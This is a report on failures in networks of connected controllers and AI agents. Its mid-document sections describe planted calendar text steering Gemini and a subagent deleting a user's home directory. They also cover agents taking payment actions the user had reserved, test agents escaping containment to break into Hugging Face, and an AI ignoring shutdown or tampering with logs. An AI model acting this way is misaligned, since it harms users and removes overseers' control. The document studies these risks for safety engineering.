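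An attacker can also interfere with the repair. Because maintenance was under way at the heating plant, the staff first assumed that a contractor had made a mistake, and reported the shutdown only for information. They began restoring the controllers at about 7.30 am, but the attackers remained in the network for more than two hours after that. Resetting the controllers to their factory settings shortened the outage but erased their logs. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the attacks on the wind and solar farms, and it now urges companies to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks.

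## Language-model agents in decision networks

The attackers in Poland reached the smaller heating plant by a route that no list of intended connections would have included. A language-model agent can create such routes in normal operation. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which the model receives a history of what has happened so far and chooses a tool, such as a web search or a database query. The result goes into the history, and the model chooses again. This loop resembles the thermostat's, except that nobody has written down the rule that turns a measurement into a command.

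### How agents differ from fixed rules

A thermostat accepts only a temperature. If the energy manager sent it "the tenants on floor 3 move out tonight", nothing would happen. A language-model agent in its place could turn down the heating, which may be useful. But it could also act on a sentence in an email that nobody meant as an instruction, or on text that an attacker planted, as when planted calendar text led Google's Gemini to operate devices in a home.

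Agents can also pass such text on to one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes research in which one manipulated image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents during their routine exchanges. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For example, if the number of affected agents doubled at every step, it would reach a million in 20 steps.

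An agent's choice of tools can link systems that nobody intended to connect. Suppose the owner of the office building gives an agent access to the calendar, the energy manager and the door system so that it can prepare meeting rooms. Through the agent, an entry in any of these systems can now change either of the others. That makes six possible links, and ten systems would have 90. An engineer can list the agent's permissions but cannot tell from the list which links it will use. Links can also change without any work on the building. Hammond and colleagues warn that a developer's update to a model could inadvertently connect or disconnect vast numbers of agents and applications.

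A language-model agent can respond to the same request with different actions, because language models usually generate text partly at random. A successful test is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than it would be for a fixed rule. An agent that takes a wrong step in 2% of runs has a 67% chance of passing 20 tests in a row. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, add that test results may no longer be valid after somebody changes the model, its instructions or its tools.

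### What agents may improve

The same flexibility could prevent some of the failures in earlier sections. A fixed rule runs as written, even in a situation its author never considered. An agent given the purpose of each rule might detect that the heater is about to cause a window to open in an empty house. Tests of SHACR suggest that language models can find such conflicts quite well if they have a graph of the home.

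Agents can also negotiate. Hammond and colleagues point out that if agents have the same goal and can communicate, one can announce its action and the others can adapt, since none has a reason to lie. The two cooling units that overcorrected the server room's temperature could agree to apply half the correction each. When agents' goals differ, AI systems might help by searching through more possible compromises or by monitoring an agreement.

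Agents can also refer a decision to a person when they detect that their reasoning is incomplete, which Pan and colleagues count as reliable behaviour. However, a single event can generate more requests than people can handle, as happened with Waymo's backlog during the San Francisco power cut.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

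| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to achieve it | Two agents must keep a lobby at 21 °C, and each leaves the job to the other |
| Conflict | Agents with different goals reach a result that is worse than necessary | Two tenants' agents both cool their floors early, exceed a shared power limit and lose cooling |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where people want them to compete | Two electricity suppliers' pricing agents keep prices high |

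In the broad sense used here, "conflict" includes any outcome that could have been better for one agent without being worse for another, so it doesn't require hostility.

Researchers tested miscoordination with two GPT-3.5 models that chose actions for simulated vehicles, based on another model's descriptions of each road scene. They trained one model to move right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to move left, as in India. The trained models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 without this training.

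This experiment reproduces the problem of Chiodo and Müller's two driverless cars. Either convention works if everyone follows it. The researchers deliberately taught the models incompatible habits, so a high failure rate was to be expected. The result does not show how often real vehicles with different conventions would meet.

The taxonomy also lists seven factors that make failures more likely. Three of them, network effects, destabilising dynamics and security, cover much of what earlier sections called cascades, feedback and attacks. The others are unequal information, the pressures of training and selection, problems of commitment and trust, and emergent agency, meaning abilities or goals that appear only when systems combine. Hammond and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete, and they accept that some failures come from incompetence or vulnerability rather than from the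 agents' goals.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) instead covers only harm that arises from interaction and could affect a large part of society. Its definition of an agent includes deterministic software, such as a heating controller, as well as people and organisations, so its subject is closer to decisioning networks in general.

Darius and colleagues work through two scenarios. In a smart electricity grid, trading agents follow one another and make prices volatile, collude without an explicit agreement, or develop their own ways of communicating. In a social welfare system, interacting agents produce an implicit form of social scoring. Darius and colleagues consider the taxonomy by Hammond and colleagues the closest to their own, and say theirs generalises many of its risks and adds others, such as those from an agent's exit.

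Classifying failures by goals helps with choosing a remedy, because better communication can fix miscoordination but may make collusion easier. Classifying them by social damage helps a regulator decide which failures deserve attention. The scenarios show how a failure could develop, but not how likely it is.

### How errors grow between agents

When one agent's output becomes another's input, mistakes can accumulate. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, such as a humorous one. After each rewrite, the model answered ten factual questions about each article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a drop of roughly 6% per rewrite. The style instructions made changes more likely, and GPT-3.5 is an old model, so a current agent that passes on a maintenance order may lose much less information.

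*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models the spread of an error through a group of agents much like an epidemic. Let *s* list how strongly the error affects each agent, and let the table *A* record which agents receive messages from which others. If *β* is the strength with which messages transmit the error and *δ* is the rate at which agents drop it, then in the early stages

*s*(*t*+1) ≈ ((1 − *δ*)*I* + *βA*) *s*(*t*)

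where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves *s* unchanged. The error grows if *βρ* is greater than *δ*, where *ρ* is the largest eigenvalue of *A* and rises as the agents become more densely connected.

Suppose five agents have the invented values *β* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.3. If all five exchange messages with one another, *ρ* is 4, and the error grows by a factor of 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 in each round. If four of them communicate only through the fifth, *ρ* is 2, the factor is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, and the error shrinks. All else being equal, a hub therefore slows the spread.

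In the experiments, however, errors quickly reached most of the group when messages went through a hub, and accumulated more slowly in decentralised groups. This may be because agents give more weight to a coordinator's messages. Doubling *β* to 0.2 in the example raises the hub's factor to 1.1 as well.

Kim and colleagues found that a coordinator can also limit the spread of errors. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, giving every arrangement the same tools and a matched computing budget. In the "independent" team, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. The other teams used a central coordinator, direct discussion between agents, or both. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of software tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement.

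The independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents generated. They are not ratios of failure rates, since the teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

The results also depended heavily on the task. The following failure ratios come from the average success rates that Kim and colleagues report:

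| Task and arrangement | Success rate | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis, one agent | 34.9% | 1 |
| Financial analysis, coordinator | 63.1% | 0.57 |
| Planning in Minecraft, one agent | 56.8% | 1 |
| Planning in Minecraft, coordinator | 28.2% | 1.7 |
| Planning in Minecraft, independent agents | 17.0% | 1.9 |

Several agents can search different financial sources at the same time, but making a wall in Minecraft, a building game, takes a few steps in a fixed order. The coordinator assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see. Because the budgets were matched, each team member also had fewer steps than an agent working alone, which may explain part of the loss.

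Kim and colleagues attribute the coordinator's lower error amplification to the fact that it checks results before combining them. This is compatible with *From Spark to Fire*, because a hub that checks messages can stop an error, while one that only repeats them can send it to every agent. A chart of which agents communicate with each other does not show whether the hub checks messages.

### Restrictions lost in delegation

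An agent that delegates a task may pass on the goal without its limits. In July 2026, a user asked an OpenAI coding agent to clean up one project folder, and a subagent doing part of the work deleted most of the user's home directory. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts this incident and tests how often agents exceed their permission when nobody is attacking them.

A set of 600 office tasks covered fields such as finance, healthcare and law. Each task combined required steps with actions that the user reserved for later approval. For example, the agents had to check pending supplier payments and prepare a batch, but were not allowed to issue any payment until the user approved it. The tool for issuing payments was available throughout, in a simulated environment.

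In some teams, the agents were peers that could hand work to one another. In others, supervisors divided the work, and only the agents at the bottom of the hierarchy used the tools. The table shows averages across five models.

| Arrangement | Tasks with all required steps completed | Tasks with a reserved action carried out |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Two peers | 87.0% | 0.8% |
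| Eight peers | 85.7% | 0.6% |
| One level of supervision, two workers | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Two levels, four workers | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Three levels, eight workers | 98.6% | 19.8% |

The hierarchies completed more tasks than the peer teams but also exceeded their permission far more often. Eight peers rarely broke the restriction, while eight workers under three levels of supervision broke it in almost a fifth of tasks, so team size does not explain the difference. A peer that receives the user's request can act on the original wording, but workers in a hierarchy depend on a supervisor's restatement.

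More than 70% of the losses happened at the first handoff, whatever the depth of the hierarchy, whereas the facts in the news articles faded a little with each handoff. Deeper hierarchies did not consistently lose the restriction more often. Xu and colleagues conclude that the added depth gave agents more opportunities to act after the restriction was lost.

Combining two models could be worse than using either one alone. Teams made up only of GPT-5.6 Sol lost or weakened the restriction in 44.7% of tasks, but in hierarchies they carried out a reserved action in only 1.0%, apparently because the workers held back anyway. When the researchers kept Sol as the leader and used the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano for the workers, the reserved-action rate rose to 24.9%, compared with 9.4% in all-Nano hierarchies. Testing the two models separately would not have revealed this, and companies have a financial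 reason to choose such a mixture.

Xu and colleagues also added a separate program that compared each action with the user's original request. This reduced violations in every model configuration, which fits their explanation that the restriction disappears in the handoff.

The experiment cannot isolate the effect of depth, because deeper hierarchies also had more handoffs and tool calls. A language model judged where each restriction disappeared, though it agreed with human reviewers on about 91% of a sample. The tasks were all office work, but in a plant room the lost restriction could be "prepare the pump, but don't start it while the technician is inside".

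### Agents that fail together

When a second agent is added to catch the first one's mistakes, multiplying their failure rates overstates the protection if both fail on the same tasks, as with the three cut-outs that shared firmware. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured the size of this error in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*.

Pairs of agents worked on retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. The first agent handed its work to the second, and a fixed program scored both. The first agent always used Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. The second used the same model, a smaller model from the same company, or a model from another company. Each pairing completed 6,000 tasks. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

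| Second agent | First agent failed | Both failed | Second agent succeeded after the first had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 2,366 | 2,177 | 8.0% |
| Smaller model, same company | 2,355 | 2,289 | 2.8% |
| Model from another company | 2,276 | 1,987 | 12.7% |

When the same model filled both positions, one agent failed 39.4% of the tasks and the other failed 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. Of the tasks on which at least one agent failed, both failed on 90%.

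This overlap could be a cascade, because the second agent received the first agent's mistakes. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore ran smaller experiments in which the agents never saw one another's output. In one, two agents using the same model still both failed on about 83% of the tasks that at least one of them failed, so they must have had weaknesses in common. The failures of different models also overlapped heavily, so some tasks were probably hard for any small model.

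Using a different model consistently weakened the association between the agents' failures, after adjusting for how often each agent failed. Choosing a model from another company as well made no consistent difference. The smaller model showed a weaker association but succeeded on fewer of the first agent's failures than a second copy of the first agent's model did, so a backup has to be good at the task as well as different.

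These models failed more than a third of the time, so the 90% figure may not apply to stronger ones. In a secondary test with Grok 4.5 as the first agent and Mistral Small as the second, joint failures were much rarer, at 33 of 1,901 tasks. Independent failures would have produced only about two, so the independence assumption was even less accurate than in the main test. The second agent failed every time the first did, so a cascade may explain much of the overlap.

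The problem could extend well beyond pairs of agents. Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to rely on a few similar foundation models (large models that developers adapt for many uses) because leading ones are so expensive to train. Kolt and colleagues warn that even a minor defect in such a model can reach every setting that uses it.

Pan and colleagues classify both the lost restrictions and the joint failures as failures of the network or its governance, rather than of a component, an agent's cycle of checks and actions, or an agent's conduct. They caution that most recent experiments of this kind are reported in preprints and use simulated tasks or faults that the researchers constructed, so the results cannot yet provide failure rates for working systems.

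### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Pan and colleagues cite the test as one of several cyber evaluations in which agents affected real systems, either by getting past their containment or by using an available connection. They see failures at all four of their levels in such cases, because an agent finds a way out, continues past the intended boundary and affects real systems without permission, while weak oversight of the test lets this happen.

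These cases are strong evidence that agents can find and use links that nobody intended them to have. They are much weaker evidence about agents doing ordinary work, such as booking meeting rooms, because the agents in these cases were assigned to find weaknesses, and Pan and colleagues note that such evaluations reduce or disable ordinary safeguards. The attack on Hugging Face also involved computers and data, so it does not show how well agents would control a motor or a valve. An agent that found a similar route to a building controller could still cause physical effects if the controller accepted its commands.

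### Agents and physical equipment

Only the calendar attack on Gemini, among the cases in this section, operated physical equipment. It controlled devices in a home through a consumer product, and researchers staged it to demonstrate a weakness. The emergency vehicles were simulated, and the payments, Minecraft walls and refunds were software tasks.

In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that groups of advanced agents already traded assets and recommended actions to military commanders. They described energy management and transport as likely future uses. Existing multi-agent systems, they said, were rare and often worked in highly controlled settings, such as automated warehouses. Kolt and colleagues discuss a hypothetical AI system that malfunctions at a wastewater plant and releases untreated effluent.

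These works document harm to data and computer systems, such as the deleted home directory, but no injury or equipment damage caused by a language-model agent. They also don't describe any pilot project or routine operation in which such agents control a plant or building.

The lack of recorded physical harm is weak evidence of safety, because nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how much the agents were used. Pan and colleagues could compare driverless cars in California because the records include the distance driven and the number of times the automated system disengaged. They found no comparable repository for language-model agents that records failures along with hours of operation, software versions and the connections between agents.

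The risk also depends on how fast the process runs. If agents negotiate the office building's set points once an hour, they have time to exchange messages, and a person has time to correct a bad agreement. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication to solve many coordination problems, but not those that require split-second decisions, such as two vehicles making way for an ambulance.

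## Safeguards and legal duties

When a process moves too fast for people to step in or for agents to negotiate, the equipment itself has to limit the damage. No single safeguard stops every kind of failure in a decisioning network, and each has drawbacks.

| Failure | Safeguard | Example in the office building | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory commands | Command priority | "Unlock" from the fire alarm overrides "lock" from the 11 pm rule | A false fire alarm opens every door |
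| Oscillation | Dead bands and rate limits | Heating stops at 21 °C, and cooling waits until 24 °C | Less steady temperatures and a slower response |
| Cascade | Compartments and automatic pauses | The badge server has its own electrical circuit | Duplicate equipment, and less help from neighbouring systems |
| Common cause | Diverse suppliers | Half the floors use another maker's thermostats | Two sets of spares, updates and training |
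| Lost contact | Local fallback | Each heater can hold 15 °C without the cloud | More capable hardware, and stored data that goes out of date |
| A wrong command from any source | Interlock | A cut-out disconnects an overheating heater | Needless trips |

Command priority gives each command a rank, and the lock follows the highest-ranking command still in force. High-ranking commands need an expiry time. Otherwise, a caretaker's Monday override of the heating may still block the energy manager's commands on Friday.

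A dead band is a range in which a controller does nothing. The office thermostats have one between 20 °C and 21 °C. If a room warms by 3 °C an hour with the heater on and cools by 1 °C an hour with it off, the heater runs for 20 minutes and stays off for 60, which makes 18 cycles a day. Narrowing the band to 0.1 °C would keep the room steadier but cycle the relay 180 times a day and wear it out sooner.

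A rate limit restricts how fast a controller can change its output. It gives other controllers time to respond, but it also slows emergency action. A fully open valve limited to moving 10% of its range each minute takes ten minutes to close.

Safeguards can also work against one another. Buying from two thermostat suppliers protects half the floors from a faulty update, but the building then has two sets of rules that may conflict.

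### A cut-out that needs no software

Suppose a bug causes a cloud service to send a heater a set point of 210 °C instead of 21.0 °C on a winter night. The heater's software should reject anything above 30 °C, but a recent update removed that check. The room sensor has fallen against a cold window and reads 12 °C, so the controller keeps the heater on. The resident notices the heat and taps "off" in the app, but the relay's contacts have welded together and the current keeps flowing.

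A thermal cut-out can still stop the heater. One common type contains a disc of two bonded metals that expand by different amounts when heated. At a preset temperature, say 80 °C at the heater's casing, the disc snaps out of shape and pulls two contacts apart. All the heater's current passes through these contacts, so the heater turns off regardless of what the relay, the controller or the cloud service is doing. The cut-out has no firmware to update and no network address to attack. In many designs, the contacts stay open until somebody presses a button on the heater.

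This protection works only if the cut-out has its own sensor and switch and needs no power from the system it protects. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an aircraft battery failure in which the safeguard lacked this independence. Valves should have opened to let fans remove the smoke, but the same failure shut down the unit that powered the smoke-removal system.

A cut-out also prevents only one kind of harm. The casing may stay at 60 °C while the room reaches 33 °C, which is dangerous for a frail resident but does not trip the cut-out. Nor can a device that only disconnects the heater stop pipes from freezing. That takes a second simple device, such as a mechanical frost thermostat that bypasses the relay below 5 °C. The heater then runs only if

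*cut-out closed* AND (*relay closed* OR *frost thermostat closed*)

With this wiring, the frost thermostat can overrule a controller that wrongly keeps the heater off, but it cannot overrule the cut-out.

### When the safeguard does the harm

If a cut-out trips needlessly while the residents are away, the flat may freeze. Lowering the cut-out's trip temperature catches more real faults but causes more needless trips. Adding cut-outs can help or hurt, depending on how they are combined. Suppose that on a given night each cut-out has a 2% chance of tripping needlessly and a 1% chance of failing to trip if the heater overheats, and that the cut-outs are independent.

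| Arrangement | Disconnects the heater needlessly | Fails to disconnect an overheating heater |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-out | 2% | 1% |
| Two, either of which can disconnect it | 3.96% | 0.01% |
| Three, at least two of which must trip | 0.12% | 0.03% |

Requiring two of three to trip reduces both risks, but it costs more and needs a reliable way to combine the three results. A shared weakness would make the real figures worse, as it did for the server room's cut-outs.

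Leveson and Thomas describe several cases in which protection worked as designed and still caused trouble. Aircraft software blocks the thrust reversers, which slow a plane after landing, unless it detects that the plane is on the ground. On one very wet runway, the wheels skimmed over the water instead of spinning normally, so the reversers stayed locked and the aircraft ran off the end. In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev landed so softly in a crosswind that the weight switches on its wheels did not activate. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy and raised engine power to stop sooner, but the reversers did not deploy and the plane accelerated towards a highway embankment.

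A less serious example occurred on Washington state's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device disabled the cars when the ferries moved, and the ferry service stopped until tow trucks had cleared the decks. The designers had treated a disabled car as the safe state, which is reasonable on a street but not on a ferry.

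### Finding dangerous commands with STPA

Before choosing safeguards, engineers must work out which commands could do harm. A traditional method, failure modes and effects analysis, examines how each component could fail. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that this method suits hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software faults are systematic, so they remain until somebody changes the design. The method also leaves out failures that emerge from the system as a whole.

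System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, instead treats safety as a control problem. It has four steps, which a heater in one flat can illustrate.

**1. Defining the losses and hazards.** A loss is anything the people involved find unacceptable, such as an injured resident or a flooded flat. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss when conditions around it are at their worst. Here the hazards are a room above 30 °C and a room below 5 °C. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to avoid the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because it does not specify which condition to prevent.

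**2. Model the control structure.** The analyst draws a diagram with commands going down and feedback going up. The resident and the energy manager both send set points through the cloud service to the heater's controller, which operates the relay. The room sensor sends the temperature back. The analyst can already see a gap, because nothing resolves a disagreement between the resident and the energy manager over the set point.

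**3. Identify unsafe control actions.** The analyst checks each command for four kinds of danger. Leveson and Thomas say no other kind is possible.

| Kind of danger | The controller's "heat on" command | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Does not send it when the room is at 4 °C | Pipes freeze |
| Provided | Sends it when the room is already at 30 °C | The resident overheats |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Sends it three hours after the room falls below 5 °C | Pipes have already frozen |
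| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Keeps it in force after the room passes 30 °C | The resident overheats |

Each entry describes the actual state of the room, not the controller's estimate of it. The analyst includes an entry even if a safeguard such as the cut-out already exists, because the safeguard may fail.

**4. Build scenarios that explain each one.** The controller might turn on the heat in a room at 30 °C because another rule opened the window at 26 °C and cold air is now blowing over the sensor. The sensor correctly measures 18 °C, the controller treats the whole room as cold, and the resident's bed on the far side gets hotter even though no component has failed.

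Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, traces a spacecraft crash through the same steps, from misleading feedback to a wrong internal model to a harmful command. The lander's legs vibrated as they unfolded, and its sensors registered the vibration as a touchdown. The computer then shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air, about 40 metres up according to the handbook.

For the flat, the analyst could move the sensor or block heating while the window is open. Blocking the heating needs its own analysis, because a window that sticks open in January would then leave the pipes to freeze.

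The fourth step is the hardest to complete. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for it because new practitioners may get stuck and reviewers need a way to find gaps. The conflict checkers that researchers built for smart homes can automate part of this step, but only for the devices and effects in their models.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the scenarios the others found and many more, at lower cost. Both helped develop the method, and the handbook gives no figures for these comparisons. STPA probably finds interactions that a list of part failures would leave out, but we can't safely conclude that it finds all of them.

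STPA is especially hard to apply to networks with several owners. Leveson and Thomas recommend drawing the system's boundary around the parts that its designers can control to some extent. In the office building, no designer controls all the products. The door supplier's diagram would not show the ventilation contractor's unannounced use of the door log. STPA is also a worst-case analysis that does not estimate probabilities, so it cannot show which of 50 scenarios is most likely.

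### STPA and loss of control of AI

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts STPA to cases where people can no longer control an AI system. (STAMP is the theory of accidents behind STPA.) The paper considers a person supervising a process that contains an AI. For the controller, actuators, sensors and process, it lists features of AI that could lead to a loss of control. Analysts can use the resulting table as prompts in STPA's fourth step.

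In one entry, a shutdown command may not take effect because the AI has different goals from those its designer intended and complies only with commands that do not interfere with its own. An AI that processes information much faster than its supervisor may also finish an action before the supervisor has decided whether to stop it. Barrett and colleagues worked through an example in which an intelligence agency uses AI agents to monitor chat messages.

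They excluded interactions between separate systems, the combined behaviour of several AI agents, and arrangements in which an AI is the controller. Their table therefore covers the supervision of one AI-based process better than it does a decisioning network. They did not compare their framework with alternatives, and they accept that no hazard analysis is guaranteed to be complete.

*Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay about Leveson's book of the same name, argues that a capable AI, unlike an ordinary heater, could act on the people and systems that supervise it, for example by tampering with logs or influencing a regulator. The essayist used one of Leveson's diagrams as a starting point for risk modelling at the UK's AI Security Institute in 2024. The essay identifies where problems could arise but does not estimate how likely they are.

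### The CISA guidance for AI in industrial equipment

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies in seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It advises owners of critical infrastructure on using AI in equipment that monitors or controls physical processes. Its four principles are to understand AI's risks, consider whether AI is needed, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and fallbacks.

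The clearest restriction is on language models, which CISA says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they are unreliable and tend to invent plausible but false information. CISA associates predictive machine-learning models with plant operations, such as spotting early signs of a fault, and language models with business networks, where they might work on data exported from the plant.

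CISA prefers designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI has no permanent route back in. This makes it harder for an attacker who takes over the AI to reach the plant's valves. But an AI that only receives data cannot adjust the valves either, so somebody has to act on its recommendations.

For AI that takes part in control, CISA recommends a human in the loop and a fallback to conventional automation or manual operation. Owners should define in advance how poor the AI's performance can get before the plant switches to the fallback. CISA also warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them, so a human in the loop cannot replace automatic limits. Staff need to keep their manual skills, for example by checking the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses.

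Owners should ask suppliers whether a product, such as a cloud-controlled bed, works without continuous internet access, and seek the right to switch off its AI features. Testing should begin on dedicated test equipment and move to the live plant only after sufficient trials.

CISA lists cascading failure from tighter coupling as a risk. It asks owners to inventory their AI components and the components that rely on them, which would reveal some undeclared consumers. But the guidance is voluntary, is written for individual organisations, and gives no method for finding harmful interactions with equipment that somebody else owns. CISA also notes that existing international AI standards were written mainly for office-type computer systems, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants.

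### EU law in December 2026

Four European Union laws impose duties on makers of connected equipment or make them liable for harm. As of December 2026, many of the most relevant duties did not yet apply.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, including safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, in road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Duties for high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

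The Act partly covers interactions. Providers must make high-risk systems as resilient as possible to errors that arise when they interact with people or other systems. They must also describe in the technical documentation how the AI interacts with outside hardware and software, where this applies. But the Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it does not apply to a conflict between two trigger-action rules.

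The **Cyber Resilience Act** (2024) covers products with digital elements, from thermostats to industrial controllers. It also covers a manufacturer's cloud service if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027.

The Act covers some interactions between devices, because it requires a product to minimise its negative effect on the availability of services that other devices or networks provide. Manufacturers must also check the third-party components they build in. However, the Act's requirements concern security, and a heater that causes a window to open in an empty house may not breach any of them.

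The **Machinery Regulation** (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027, comes closest to addressing the problem. It covers equipment with moving parts, such as a motorised gate. Neither connecting another device to a machine nor the loss or return of the machine's network connection may lead to a hazardous situation. A company that combines several machines into an assembly that works as a whole takes on the manufacturer's duties for the assembly. But most household appliances fall outside the regulation, and the rule on connected devices does not obviously cover two machines that affect each other only through light or heat.

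The **Product Liability Directive** (2024) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets individuals claim compensation for injury and for damage to property that they do not use solely for work. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including products connected to it.

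A thermostat that is safe only when used alone could count as defective. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. But liability applies only after the harm, and a maker that cannot see another company's cooling system could argue that nobody could have foreseen its product's effect on that system.

Three of these laws place preventive duties mainly on the maker of each product, while the directive gives makers a financial reason to consider what else is in the building. None of the four generally requires anyone to test the products together in an ordinary office building.

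### Classifying risk by sector or by connection

In *A Networks-of-Networks Perspective on AI Policy*, Shur-Ofry argued in early 2024 that the AI Act's categories rely too heavily on where people use a system. Email and web search do not clearly count as high-risk, but an error in either can spread to a hospital or a transport network. She proposed adding interconnectedness to the criteria for a system's level of risk. General-purpose models that many other systems use would then deserve more scrutiny than models in closed environments. A market that relies on a few such models would also deserve more scrutiny.

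The office building supports part of her argument. One thermostat is unimportant to the power grid, but a cloud service that can simultaneously switch 100,000 heaters of 1.5 kW each controls 150 MW. Labeling the individual thermostat by sector would not account for that combined load.

Her evidence includes the network models of Buldyrev, Bashan and their colleagues, and the 2011 power failure in Cyprus that led the water supply to collapse. She acknowledges that this research is at an early stage. In simulations by Korkali and colleagues, extra links could make a grid safer, so a regulator who merely counted links would penalise a useful monitoring connection as much as a dangerous one. It would be better to ask what each component does when a link fails or delivers a wrong command, but that takes more expertise than assigning a sector.

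Kolt and colleagues make a related complaint that the Act's definition of "systemic risk" largely ignores cascades. This is somewhat unfair, because the part they quote leaves out the end of the definition, which refers to effects that can spread at scale "across the value chain". Still, the definition concerns only the most capable general-purpose models, so it would not cover a cascade among thermostats, chargers and grid protection relays.

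One recommendation is that regulators act early and revise the rules as evidence arrives. The reasoning is by analogy with a pandemic, in which closing a border helps most before anyone knows how far the disease has spread. But early action rests on little information, and manufacturers cannot easily redesign equipment with a 15-year service life every time a rule changes.

### Registers, licences and automatic shutoff

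As a first step, Chiodo and Müller propose a public register of important algorithmic systems that describes what each does, where it operates and who controls it. They concede that registering everything is infeasible and that most companies would object to revealing trade secrets. The register could therefore begin with the riskiest systems or the largest companies, or even with government systems alone.

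They support this with a calculation. If a share *r* of all systems is registered, neither system is registered in about (1 − *r*)² of pairs. Registering 10% of systems would therefore cover 19% of possible interactions, and registering 70% would cover 91%.

These figures assume that registering one system in a pair is enough. If a pair is safe only when both are registered, the share is *r*², so registering 10% of systems makes 1% of pairs safe, and registering 70% makes 49% safe. Which formula fits depends on the problem. Either bookseller could have stopped the price spiral by switching off its own program, but a driverless car that stops for an oncoming car may still be hit. Both formulas also count every pair equally, although most pairs of systems never interact.

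Secrecy may be less of an obstacle than it seems. To prevent many collisions, a company would only have to publish facts such as its product's maximum gain, the voltage at which it disconnects and its response to lost contact, not its code. But an attacker could also read a register of these facts, and Soltan and colleagues had similar concerns about public data on the power grid. Limiting access to grid operators and other suppliers would reduce that risk but make the register less useful to everyone else. Somebody would also have to update the register with every software update.

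Chiodo and Müller's second proposal is to license the companies or people who develop and deploy algorithms. Applicants would take a test in safe practice, and a regulator could revoke the licence of anyone whose work caused harm. They consider the cost low and see no strong reason to limit licensing to high-risk fields, but they discuss where to set a threshold. Without one, a resident who writes a rule to open a window at 26 °C might need a licence. Training could teach developers to look for interactions, but two licensed developers unaware of each other's products can still cause a collision.

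The third proposal is compulsory monitoring, with an automatic shutoff for systems that suddenly become much faster, larger or more erratic. Chiodo and Müller suggest that a limit of $1 million in trades a minute could have saved Knight Capital, whose faulty software traded about $29 million a minute. They do not give the firm's normal trading rate, and a limit below that rate would stop ordinary business.

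An automatic shutoff makes most sense where stopping is safe, as it usually is for a trading program. Stopping a ventilator or a moving car could be dangerous. Even where stopping one device is safe, a rule that stops thousands of devices under the same conditions creates a new common cause of failure, like the rule that disconnected many of Virginia's data centres together in 2024. A regulator that required shutoffs would therefore have to stagger their thresholds or reconnection times and know which devices share a grid.

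## Whether accidents in tightly connected systems are inevitable

A compulsory shutoff that stops thousands of devices at once is a safeguard, but it also creates a danger. Charles Perrow thought this problem was general, and argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems which are both complex and tightly coupled will inevitably have serious accidents, however well people run them. He called these accidents normal because they follow from the system's structure, not because they are frequent.

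### Perrow's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Connecting components creates more interactions than designers can list.
2. Some of these interactions are harmful.
3. In a tightly coupled system, nobody has time to stop them.
4. Adding safeguards adds more interactions.

Serious accidents will therefore occur.

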